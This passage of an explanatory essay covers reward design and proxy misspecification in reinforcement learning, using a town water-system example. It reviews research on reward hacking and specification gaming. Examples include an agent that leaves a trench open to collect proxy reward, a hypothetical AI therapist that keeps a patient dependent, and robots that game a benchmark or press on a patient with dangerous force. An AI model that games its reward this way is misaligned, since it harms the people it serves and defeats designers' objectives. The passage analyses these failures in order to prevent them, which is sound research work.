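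They also point out that the answers can never contradict one another, since the program never asks the same question twice. But this also means that a mistaken answer goes unnoticed. Suppose the engineer's real ratio is 30 and she answers the first question wrongly. The program then searches only between 50 and 100, and even if she answers the other six questions correctly, it settles just above 50. If she is right 95 per cent of the time, she has a 70 per cent chance of getting through 7 questions without a mistake, but less than a 1 per cent chance of getting through 100. A designer should repeat some questions, or fit a model that allows for errors, as the Bradley–Terry formula does.

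### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Asking why each aim matters leads the designer from means to ends. But choosing the easiest set of measurements that covers those ends leads back to means, because causes are often easier to measure than their effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how badly rewarding means can turn out.

Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state worth 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and arrives at an instrumental goal, which is worth −1. From there it can move on to the terminal goal, which is worth M, and then it returns to the common state. It can also stay at the instrumental goal for as long as it likes. The best policy always moves on, and Marklund and colleagues calculate its average reward per step as

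ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

Replacing the town's lead mains could follow this pattern. Each day there is a 1 per cent chance of a permit. The crew then opens a trench, which blocks the street and gives a reward of −1 that day. The next day it installs a new main, for a reward of 100, and goes back to waiting. The reward averages 0.97 per day.

Suppose the designer gives an open trench a reward of +1, because nobody can replace a main without one. Leaving the trench open forever now earns a proxy reward of 1 per day, while replacing mains earns (0.01 × 1 + 0.01 × 100) / 1.02, or about 0.99. The system therefore leaves the trench open, and the true average falls to −1, the worst possible result, even though the reward for a trench is only a hundredth of the reward for a new main.

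Marklund and colleagues describe the confusion with a mixture, up to a change of scale and an added constant:

proxy reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

A state's *value* is the total reward expected from that state onwards under the best policy, measured relative to the long-run average. However small β is, the best policy for the proxy is provably the worst policy under the true reward if M is large enough and ε is small enough. For the trench, a β of about 0.02 is enough.

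A small β can still be a large error. The value of an open trench is about 97 higher than that of waiting for a permit, so 2 per cent of that difference outweighs the trench's true reward of −1. For smaller β, the proof needs a more extreme environment. Its conditions hold when M exceeds 9/β² and ε is below β/3, which for β = 0.1 means an end worth more than 900. The theorem covers only this three-state example, and the paper leaves a general version to later work.

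A reward learned from people can contain the most extreme form of this confusion. If people compare single steps from the same state and judge them by where they lead, standard reward learning recovers the value instead of the reward. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, the agent then stays at the instrumental goal whenever M is above about 1.01. If people compare longer runs, the result is a mixture of reward and value. In an experiment that Ibarz and colleagues published in 2018, an agent stalled on the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge, which fits this account.

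Marklund and colleagues also cite a 1998 experiment in which an agent riding a bicycle earned reward for moving closer to a goal and learned to circle it. Their hypothetical cases include an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion briefly at first, then for longer. A system rewarded for each brief success could keep asking for brief ones, because a cured patient would leave and provide no more reward.

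They identify two properties that make an environment risky. High-reward states are hard to visit often, and the agent can visit some states with high value but below-average reward as often as it likes. The trench has both properties, but pressure and dosing have neither, because the town can have safe water every day and days with good pressure are no worse than other days. Measuring pressure and dosing instead of contamination is therefore much easier to defend.

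The two cases should also be treated differently because only one involves a later choice by the system. After opening the trench, the crew still has to choose to install the new main. If the designer had drawn that choice as a cause of "main replaced", an open trench would not have covered it. No such choice comes between dosing the water and whether it is contaminated.

The designer can also use an upstream measure as evidence instead of rewarding it directly. If the system's reward is the estimated share of safe taps, given the pressure and dosing, the reward stops rising when extra pressure would no longer make the water safer. Shaping rewards encourage progress to help a limited learner, and some of them leave the best policy unchanged. In theory, penalizing each action by how far it falls short of the best available one also leaves the best policy unchanged, but Marklund and colleagues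 report an earlier finding that agents trained on approximations of that reward did poorly.

### What happens to everything else

A reward also affects work that it doesn't measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses the argument over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In the paper's model, an employee divides effort among several tasks. The employer sees only noisy signals of that effort, and pays a fixed amount plus a bonus that depends on the signals.

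When the burden of work on an employee depends only on total effort, a bonus for one task takes effort away from the others. The harder those other tasks are to measure, the smaller the bonus should be, and the best contract may have no bonus at all. Suppose a repair crew on a fixed wage works eight hours a day and doesn't mind how it divides them between mains with sensors and mains without. If the benefit is the square root of the product of the hours spent on each, four hours on each gives 4. Any bonus for better sensor readings would lead the crew to spend all eight hours on the mains with sensors, which would reduce the benefit to 0.

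A fixed wage works because people will do some work without a bonus. A system trained only on a constant reward would learn nothing, so that remedy doesn't transfer. Two of Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedies do transfer. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and can restrict competing activities instead of paying people to avoid them. The town could let the system control dosing, leave pipe replacement to engineers, and forbid the system to send treated water only past the sensors. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) develops the comparison with contracts, which also require people to translate their goals into terms that somebody can implement.

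*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens to attributes of the world that a proxy reward omits. In the model, people want more of every attribute, but a shared resource limit prevents them from having everything. The proxy counts only some of the attributes. If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the system could reduce one further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

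Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but rewards only the first two. The squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. With invented starting levels, a proxy equal to the sum of the first two, and equal reductions in the others, the results are:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True total |
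|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the proxy helps at first and later does harm. The loss is limited here because the omitted attributes cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can exceed any limit if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and if a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns tend to make the second condition true.

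In the model, all attributes compete for the same resource, which isn't always true. A new main can both improve pressure and remove lead, so a system rewarded only for pressure might reduce lead as well. The town should worry most about omitted attributes that the system can trade away, such as the condition of the pipes, which it could neglect to save money for pumping.

One remedy is to hold the omitted attributes constant, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is difficult when there are many and nobody has a full list. Another is to keep changing the proxy so that it rewards whichever attributes currently bring the most benefit for the resource they use. In the table, the designer should reward revenue and engagement quality until all four levels reach 5, and then stop. This method is guaranteed to work only if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared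 with how often the designer checks. If the system might waste resources, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off immediately. The designer must also be able to see the omitted attributes, which the town mostly can't.

### Testing the claim that distortion is inevitable

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI agents. They claim that any optimised agent will put too little effort into whatever its evaluation leaves out, whatever the training method. They call this reward hacking, although it is a weaker failure than falling below a reference policy. The argument begins with four axioms that they think no alignment researcher could deny:

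- Quality has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does.
- The agent responds to the evaluation.
- The agent's resources are finite.

The four axioms are hard to dispute, but they do not imply the conclusion. An evaluator could give a single score equal to the designer's true objective. All four axioms can hold because the score has one dimension, yet an agent that maximises it does exactly what the designer wants. The proof also needs the evaluator to score some dimensions separately and ignore the others completely, an assumption that Wang and Huang build into the agent's objective.

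One argument against using a single overall score is that it lets the agent improve in only one direction, but this does no harm if the direction is right. A better argument is that a real evaluator can't compute the true objective because it doesn't see enough of the world, though this is an objection to limited observation rather than to using a single score.

If one accepts the extra assumption, the size of the distortion depends on λ, the extent to which the agent follows the evaluation instead of the designer's real aims. When the designer gives a dimension weight w and the evaluation gives it weight r, the agent acts as if its weight were

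λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation scores it, and (1 − λ)w if not

Unavoidable distortion is not always serious. Suppose the town cares equally about dosing, pressure and pipe repair, with w = 1 for each, but the evaluation scores only dosing and pressure, with r = 1. If results grow with the square root of effort, the ideal split is a third of the effort on each. With λ = 0.5, the agent spends only 11 per cent of its effort on repair, but the total benefit falls by less than 4 per cent. With λ = 0.9, it spends 0.5 per cent on repair and the benefit falls by about 14 per cent.

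Wang and Huang divide the agent's weight for each dimension by the designer's to get a *distortion index*, which designers could calculate before deployment. Effort depends on how the weights compare with one another, so they are wrong to say that a scored dimension gets too much effort exactly when its index is above 1. If the evaluation gives dosing a weight of 1.1 and pressure a weight of 10, with λ = 0.5, dosing has an index of 1.05 but gets only 3.5 per cent of the effort. In their model, the dimension with the lowest index never gets more than its ideal share.

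In a fifth axiom, Wang and Huang assume that an agent with T tools has at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions of quality, where α is the share of pairs of tools that interact. If α = 0.5 and the evaluation covers three dimensions per tool, coverage falls from 92 per cent with 10 tools to 12 per cent with 100. To prevent this, spending on evaluation would have to grow roughly with the square of the number of tools. But the count gives every interaction equal weight, and one test of the finished product can reflect many interactions at once. For example, a laboratory test for bacteria at the tap reflects how dosing, pumping and flushing worked together, though it doesn't identify which of them failed.

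### Checking a stand-in against the real outcome

In medicine, researchers often can't wait years to learn whether a drug prolongs life, so they measure a *surrogate* that responds sooner. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a standard for surrogates in 1989. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, a surrogate S must help predict the true outcome T, and it must also account for everything the treatment Z does to that outcome:

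rate of T given S and Z = rate of T given S

Once researchers know the surrogate, in other words, knowing which treatment a patient received should not change their prediction.

The town could apply this test to its laboratory checks for bacteria. Suppose it tries a heavier chlorine dose, which kills more bacteria but also corrodes old pipes and releases lead:

| Dose | Share of days that pass | Cases per 1,000 households on passing days | Cases on failing days | Average |
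|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 90% | 1 | 10 | 1.9 |
| Heavy | 98% | 3 | 10 | 3.1 |

Under both doses, failing days bring more illness than passing days, so the check predicts illness. A designer who relied on the rates for the usual dose would expect the heavy dose to reduce the average to 1.2, but it rises to 3.1. Testing Prentice's condition reveals the problem, because passing days bring three times as many cases under the heavy dose as under the usual one.

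The same thing happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats. After a heart attack, frequent irregular beats predict death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, against placebos in about 1,500 patients whose irregular beats the drugs had suppressed. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. The drugs improved the surrogate but more than doubled the death rate.

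Prentice's condition serves a similar purpose to Shi and Knox's coverage rule, but it can be tested against data, while the coverage rule relies on the designer's graph. Prentice's condition also shows which missing causes matter most. If rooftop tanks cause the same amount of illness whatever the system does, leaving them out doesn't change which policy is best. But if the system saves money by cutting off the supply at night, so that households rely more on their tanks, leaving them out can make a harmful policy look good.

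The condition is difficult to establish in practice. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, tests whether relapses in the first year can stand in for worsening disability at two years. Its version of Prentice's criteria requires the treatment's effect on disability to become statistically insignificant after adjusting for relapses. A small trial can pass that test because it has too few patients to detect the remaining effect. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes Prentice's main requirement as a very high and probably unrealistic standard. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for reporting trials, describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

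The guideline also describes *principal stratification*, which compares what would happen to the same people with and without the treatment. It requires that the treatment can affect the outcome only if it affects the surrogate, and that the surrogate predicts the outcome well. This states the causal requirement more directly, but researchers need further assumptions to check it because nobody can observe the same person with and without the treatment.

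Economists often combine several early measurements into a *surrogate index*, a method developed by Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang. They use older data to predict the long-term outcome from the early measurements, then estimate a new programme's effect on that prediction. In a job-training experiment in California, employment during the first year and a half was enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years. The method works if the programme affects the long-term outcome only through the measurements in the index, and if those measurements still predict the outcome as they did in the older data.

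Several measurements make the first condition more plausible. In the town, an index with both bacteria and lead tests would expose the problem with the heavy dose. But the second condition is harder to meet when a system trains on the index, because training favours actions that raise the index, including ones that nobody took in the older data. A strong past correlation doesn't remove this danger, although it can help bound the loss if the designer limits how far the system optimises. The town could try the trained policy in a few randomly chosen districts and compare clinic visits there with visits in districts that have the same index but kept the old policy. If the visits differ by more than chance would explain, the index doesn't capture everything about the policy that affects clinic visits.

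## Adapting the reward to a learner with limited search

Even a reward that matches the objective exactly can be hard to learn from. Suppose a dead-end main in the town becomes clean only after the system takes ten particular steps in order, choosing among four actions each time, and the reward arrives at the end. A system that initially acts at random succeeds about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576), and every failure scores the same. When the reward is delayed, the system must also work out which earlier actions mattered. Exact planning is infeasible for a whole town, so the system plans only a few steps ahead and misses any later reward.

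*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) points out that countless reward functions have the same best policy, but an agent learns that policy much faster from some than from others. A designer can therefore look among these for one that is easier to learn from. If the learner is severely limited, a reward with a different best policy may work better.

### Rewarding progress without changing the best policy

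Suppose flushing a main takes three days, and the reward counts households that gain or lose safe water compared with doing nothing. On each of the first two days, closed valves leave two households without water, for a reward of −2. On the third day ten households gain safe water, for a reward of 10, and the run ends. With γ = 0.9 the return is −2 − 1.8 + 8.1 = 4.3, so the job is worth doing. But a planner that searches only two days ahead counts only the two losses, so it never starts.

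The designer can help by rewarding progress. A *potential* Φ gives each state a number for how promising it is. *Potential-based shaping* adds the following to the reward whenever the system moves from state s to state s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the best policy unchanged. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, give the derivation for a more general case. Over a run of n steps, the discounted additions come to

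(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹(γΦₙ − Φₙ₋₁) = γⁿΦₙ − Φ₀

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the run ends at a potential of 0, or goes on forever with bounded potentials, only −Φ₀ is left. The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so every return from that state changes by the same amount.

For the flushing job, let the potential be 0 at the start, 5 after the first day, 10 after the second and 0 at the end:

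| Day | Original reward | Addition | Discounted addition | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4 | 3.6 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −8.1 | 0 |

The discounted additions sum to zero, so the return is still 4.3. But now a planner that looks only one day ahead starts the job, because 2.5 is better than 0. It also finishes, because waiting after the second day would add 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1.

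A plain bonus doesn't have this property. Suppose the designer gives a bonus of 5 for completing the first day's work. The system can close the valves one day, reopen them the next, and repeat forever. Each two-day cycle earns −2 + 5 = 3, for a discounted total of 15.8, while finishing the job earns 9.3. The true return from repeating the cycle is −10.5. With the potential, the system would gain 4.5 for closing the valves and lose 4.5, after discounting, for reopening them.

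The cancellation depends on how the run ends. If each training run stops after the second day, the system keeps 4.5 + 3.6 = 8.1 for an unfinished job. The designer can set the potential to 0 at the last step or make the runs longer. Lidayan and colleagues prove that a policy chosen to maximise the shaped reward over k steps loses at most 2γᵏ times the largest potential over those steps. For a potential of 10 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 16.2 when k = 2 and 0.1 when k = 50.

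The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, since the learner would then need to look only one step ahead. Anyone who knew those values would already have solved the problem, so designers use rough guesses. Shi and Knox complain that shaping terms tend to encode people's ideas of how to do a task. A bad idea expressed as a potential can't change the best policy, but it can still slow learning.

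### Potentials based on beliefs

The town often can't see how far a job has got, so it must compute the potential from observations or a belief. The sum still cancels, because the derivation works for any sequence of numbers. Lidayan and colleagues cite 2016 work by Eck and colleagues, who defined potentials over beliefs for planning in POMDPs.

However, the program must subtract the same potential when the system leaves a situation as it added when the system arrived. Suppose the system earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for reaching a belief with a potential of 5. Engineers then retrain the model, which now gives the same situation a potential of 3. If the program subtracts 3 at the next step, the system keeps an unearned 1.8 after discounting. The program should therefore store the old potential and subtract that, especially if the system can influence the retraining.

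The potential's effect also depends on which feature of the belief it measures. After a low chlorine reading, a tap is safe with probability 0.39. If the potential is ten times that probability, it is 3.9, and its expected value after an accurate laboratory test is also 3.9, because the possible increase and decrease average out. This potential therefore does not encourage the system to test. A potential that measures certainty does, because the test removes all the uncertainty about the tap, which is about 0.97 bits.

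Shaping can't replace a missing objective. For example, if solvent in the wells doesn't affect any observation, a potential computed from observations can't favour a clean well over a contaminated one.

### The best reward for a limited agent

Potential-based shaping keeps the best policy fixed, but a limited learner may never find that policy. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, ask instead which reward leads a particular agent to do best by the designer's standard. They define the *optimal reward function* as

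R\* = the candidate reward R that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history that the agent produces while learning from R in an environment drawn from a known distribution, and F is the designer's score for that history. If the candidates include the objective, R\* does at least as well as the objective by definition, but it is an open question when R\* does better.

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested this with an agent that could not see most of its world. The agent is a simulated bird on a grid of nine squares that form three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the others. The objective is the number of worms eaten. The bird sees its own location, whether it is hungry, and whether there is a worm on its square. It can plan any number of steps ahead, but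 it wrongly treats what it sees as the complete state, so it can't remember which corridors it has just found empty.

The candidate rewards were weighted sums of two quantities. One was 1 after eating and 0 otherwise. The other was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights by simulation, then measured each agent over 200,000 steps, averaged over 200 trials:

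| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Rewarded with the best weights found | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Tracks a belief about the worm | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The agent given the true objective did far worse than chance, probably because it kept repeating a plan based on a wrong model. The best reward weighted eating at 0.147 and novelty at 0.989. With this reward, the bird patrolled the corridors and achieved about 65 per cent of what an agent with a proper memory did.

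In another experiment the bird could see the worm, and Sorg and colleagues varied how many steps ahead it planned. Changing the reward made no difference at a depth of 0, where the bird acted randomly, or at 8 and above, where it could plan a route to any worm. In between, the better reward sometimes helped as much as two extra steps of planning. A designer who gives the system a stronger planner should therefore reconsider any reward tuned for the weaker one, since the novelty term might only make the system wander.

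Singh and colleagues found a similar effect in a grid with two boxes that could contain food. In one version, there was no food for the first half of the agent's 20,000-step life. Of the 54,000 reward functions they tried, the best one gave −0.01 for opening a box, slightly better than the −0.05 for ordinary hunger. The agent learned where the boxes were and how to open them before any food appeared. With some other rewards, agents opened the boxes even more often but neglected to eat, confusing means with ends as in the example of the town's open trench.

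To run the search, the designer must be able to score every candidate by the true objective. This is easy for simulated worms, but the town would need a simulator in which all 1,000 taps are visible, and the result would be only as good as that simulator. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that adjusts the reward while the agent is running, which avoids a separate search but still requires a score.

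### Bonuses for gathering information

The novelty term is one of many bonuses that researchers use to encourage exploration, often under the name *intrinsic motivation*. Lidayan and colleagues explain such bonuses with a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*, in which the state includes everything the agent has observed so far as well as its physical situation. Schulze and Evans used the same idea to make information valuable to a planner. If V(s, h) is the return that an ideal learner expects in situation s after history h, and h₀ is the history at the start, then

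V(s, h) = [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)] + V(s, h₀)

The part in brackets is the *value of information*, and the last term is the *value of opportunity*. Finding out which main leaks raises the town's value of information. Having a repair crew near the oldest pipes raises its value of opportunity. A bonus helps when it makes up for a learner's poor estimate of either value, and misleads the learner when it doesn't track them. For example, a bonus for surprise rewards an agent for watching a television that changes channel at random, even though the agent learns nothing useful from it.

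Lidayan and colleagues prove two results about which bonuses are safe. One is that in *meta-learning*, where an outer process trains a learning algorithm, a bonus is guaranteed to leave the best algorithm unchanged in every environment if and only if it has the form γΦ(h′) − Φ(h), where Φ may depend on the whole history.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, where training produces a fixed policy, that form is not enough. Each run's total reward still includes a term for the potential at its end, which may differ between policies. The other result adds two conditions, that Φ is bounded and never falls during training. Φ must then eventually almost stop rising, after which no policy can gain more than a tiny amount from it, so the best policy for the shaped reward is nearly the best for the true one. The proof assumes that all runs have the same length, so when one ends early, the designer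 has to add its remaining bonuses at the last step.

| Bonus | Safe or exploitable |
|---|---|
| Potential: how many different levers the agent has tried | Safe: the bonus becomes constant |
| Randomness of the last ten lever pulls | Exploitable: the agent keeps pulling useless levers |
| Potential: the farthest a car has ever got from the valley floor | Safe |
| The car's current distance from the valley floor | Exploitable: the car avoids the goal |
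| Error in predicting the next observation | Exploitable: the agent watches the random television |

In the lever test, only one of 100 levers gave a reward. With the count of levers as a potential, the agent tried more of them and still settled on the right one, but with the randomness bonus it went back and forth between the right lever and the others.

In the other test, a car had to build up speed by rolling back and forth in a valley before it could climb out. Rewarding its current distance from the bottom got it further uphill early in training, but it later learned to stay away from the goal and collect the bonus. Using current distance as an ordinary potential removed that incentive but didn't help the car learn, perhaps because it lost reward every time it rolled back. A bonus can therefore be safe, in that it won't spoil the final policy, and still be useless. Using the farthest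 distance reached so far worked better, because that distance never falls.

The town could use the number of different taps it has tested as a potential. This number can't exceed 1,000 and never falls, so the system would gain nothing by retesting one convenient tap every day. But pipes corrode, so a five-year-old test is weak evidence about today's water, and the potential doesn't reward repeating it. If the town let old tests expire, the potential could fall, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

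### Trial and error

Most practitioners don't use any of this theory. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92 per cent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that trial and error was also used in all eight publications whose authors described how they designed the reward. Only one of the ten papers it examined closely fully described the reward, the discount factor, the conditions that end a run and the length of a time step.

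A reward is *overfit* if it beats some alternative in the setting where the designer tuned it but loses to that alternative across a wider range of algorithms and settings. Booth and colleagues looked for overfitting in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step, and its score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

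Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by score. The rankings barely agreed between training settings, which suggests that a reward that is good in one setting may not be good in another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, agreement was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates. One function scored at most about 20,000 over a whole training run with a discount factor of 0.99, and at least 87,000 with 0.8. Some of the disagreement may arise because they had removed only the obviously wrong functions, leaving some that describe the wrong task at one discount factor but not another.

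Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning then had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in easy layouts, 15 had overfit. One participant tried a reward that scored 138,092 with a standard algorithm, then submitted another that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

More seriously, 53 per cent submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least some layouts. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Each number looks reasonable by itself, but together they lead the agent never to eat when food and water are nine steps apart. An agent that stays at the water and drinks gets 0.3 per step. If it leaves to eat, it gets 0.7 more per step than by staying for about ten steps, until it becomes thirsty,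 and then 1.3 less per step on the nine-step walk back. The trip therefore lowers its total reward by about 4.7.

Booth and colleagues found that 83 per cent of participants chose reward values by judging how good each state was, while only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time. They also found that 97 per cent added shaping terms, although every available algorithm could learn from the score alone. The participants were mostly students working on one toy problem, but on larger problems a designer has more reward values to get wrong.

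A designer can detect some of these mistakes without training anything. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes a study in which 11 practitioners chose between reward functions for a similar task. The researchers ranked 12 runs by the task's own score and presented the ranking as a domain expert's. In one condition, participants also saw a number measuring how closely each reward function reproduced that ranking. The reward above would score badly on this check if the ranked runs included one of endless drinking. But the check can't detect overfitting, because it doesn't involve a learner.

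### Rewards written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models to design rewards by trial and error. In a typical method, the model reads a description of the task and the environment's source code, then writes several reward functions as short programs. The method trains a policy on each function, keeps the best function and prompts the model to revise it based on the results. In one round of a method called Eureka, the model wrote eight rewards for teaching a robot arm to press a button. The policy trained on the best reward succeeded in 89 per cent of attempts, while the policy trained on the worst never succeeded.

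*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) rebuilds 14 such methods in a common framework and compares six of them on simulated robots, with equal amounts of training. It describes the task as the optimal reward problem of Singh and colleagues, with a language model doing the search. REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and the other five methods performed similarly to one another. Of the 30 design choices the paper also tests, only four clearly helped, including giving the model a summary of the training results and keeping the version of the policy that scored highest during training instead of the last one. Two new methods that combine a few simple choices ranked above all six, and one of the two never used the benchmark's own score.

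Those rankings depend on the benchmark score, so two of the paper's authors watched recordings and rated whether each robot had done the task and whether it had done it naturally. Their ratings of success agreed fairly well with the benchmark for robot arms (a correlation of 0.78), but only weakly for robots assisting patients (0.36) and for humanoid robots (0.26). Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Simple scripts that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place scored about as well. A robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

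There were only two raters, and they weren't impartial because they also wrote the paper, but no more are needed to reject that robot. The force doesn't show on video, so a person or a model that judges success from images would probably miss it. Some methods use such a model in place of the benchmark score, and the paper recommends giving that model the measurements the task depends on.

Automated search can also overfit, because it tries many rewards on one learner and keeps the one that scores highest. If eight rewards are equally good and each measured score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score will be about 7 points too high on average. The town should therefore retrain with the chosen reward several times, preferably using a second algorithm, before trusting its score. The town would also have to run the search in a simulator. If the simulator has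 no lead pipes, a reward that omits lead will score as well as one that includes it, no matter how many candidates the language model writes.

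## Limiting how far the proxy is optimised

The town's proxy reward will disagree with the objective somewhere, whoever writes it. An imperfect proxy is harmless if a policy with a higher proxy return never has a lower true return. Skalse, Howe, Krasheninnikov and Krueger showed in 2022 that such proxies hardly exist when a system can choose freely among policies. The designer therefore has to limit how hard the system optimises the proxy, or how far its behaviour moves from behaviour people already know.

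### Proxies that never reverse a comparison

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions R and R′ *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J(π, R) > J(π′, R) and J(π′, R′) > J(π, R′)

where J is the expected return under the named reward. One reversed comparison is enough, so a hackable proxy does not always lead to reward hacking, in which the system does worse than the reference policy. Two reward functions are *equivalent* if they rank every pair of policies in the same way, ties included. A reward function is *trivial* if all the policies get the same return.

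*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the two main theorems and adds a missing condition to the one about finite sets. Both assume finitely many states and actions:

- If the set of policies contains an open set, any two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable on it are equivalent on it.
- On any finite set of policies whose visit counts do not all lie on one line, every reward function has a non-trivial partner that is unhackable with it but not equivalent to it.

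A policy's visit counts are the expected discounted numbers of times it takes each action in each state. A set of policies contains an open set if it includes some policy that gives every action a positive probability, along with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's.

Suppose the town can flush a main, adjust the chlorine or do nothing each day. These actions are worth 3, 2 and 0 under the objective, and 3, 1 and 0 under the proxy, so both rank the actions in the same order. For any policy that does each of them on some share of days, moving 2 per cent of all days from adjusting the chlorine to the other two actions, split equally, raises the daily average by 0.01 under the proxy but lowers it by 0.01 under the objective.

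If the only policies are to flush every day, adjust every day or do nothing every day, this can't happen. A proxy that assigns them 3, 3 and 0 is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse policy above a better one. It is not equivalent to the objective, because it scores flushing and adjusting equally and the objective doesn't. All the proxies guaranteed by the theorem on finite sets differ from the objective only in this way, where one of the two has a tie and the other doesn't.

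The added condition excludes sets of policies such as "never flush, flush on half of days, always flush". These policies lie on a line along which every reward rises, falls or stays constant, so a non-trivial proxy ranks them either exactly as the objective does or in exactly the reverse order.

Excluding bad policies doesn't avoid the impossibility result. The paper's general theorem also applies to the set of all policies whose return is within a fixed distance of the best, and to the set of nearly deterministic policies. But none of these results gives the size of the reversal, which was only 0.01 in the example. They rule out a proxy that is never wrong about a comparison, which is a stricter standard than the town needs.

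### Errors in the world model

A system that plans with a learned world model can make the same kind of mistake even when its reward is correct. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two models *exploitable* if one gives some policy π a higher return than another policy π′ and the other model ranks them in the opposite order. It proves the parallel result that every pair of non-trivial, non-equivalent models is exploitable if the set of policies contains an open set.

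The earlier proof does not apply here, because a policy's return is linear in the rewards but not in the probabilities of moving between states. The new proof relies on the return being a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. If some small change to a policy raises the return under one model and lowers it under the other, the models are exploitable. If no such change exists anywhere in the open set, the paper shows that the two models rank all policies identically.

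The paper finds no counterpart to the theorem on finite sets and presents this as bad news, but its counterexample is less worrying than that suggests. Every possible model ranks the three policies in the counterexample in the same order, so there are no non-equivalent models. A designer choosing among those three policies could safely use any model.

The paper also gives a result about the size of the reversal. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the two models never differ by more than δ in the probability of any event at the next step. Then they cannot disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε in both directions, provided that

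1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

The left side is the effective planning horizon. If the town tolerates reversals worth one day's reward, then ε = 1 and the right side is 1 + 1/√δ. A model whose probabilities are within 1 per cent of the truth is then safe for a horizon of 11 days. A horizon of 100 days needs probabilities within about 0.01 per cent of the truth, which no model of buried pipes will achieve.

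The limit is exact for the worst environment, and the town's errors would probably do less damage than the worst case. Shortening the horizon to 11 days would also make the system nearly ignore slow harms such as lead, because a reward a month away would count for only about 6 per cent of the same reward today. The theorems assume that the system observes the whole state.

### Correlated proxies

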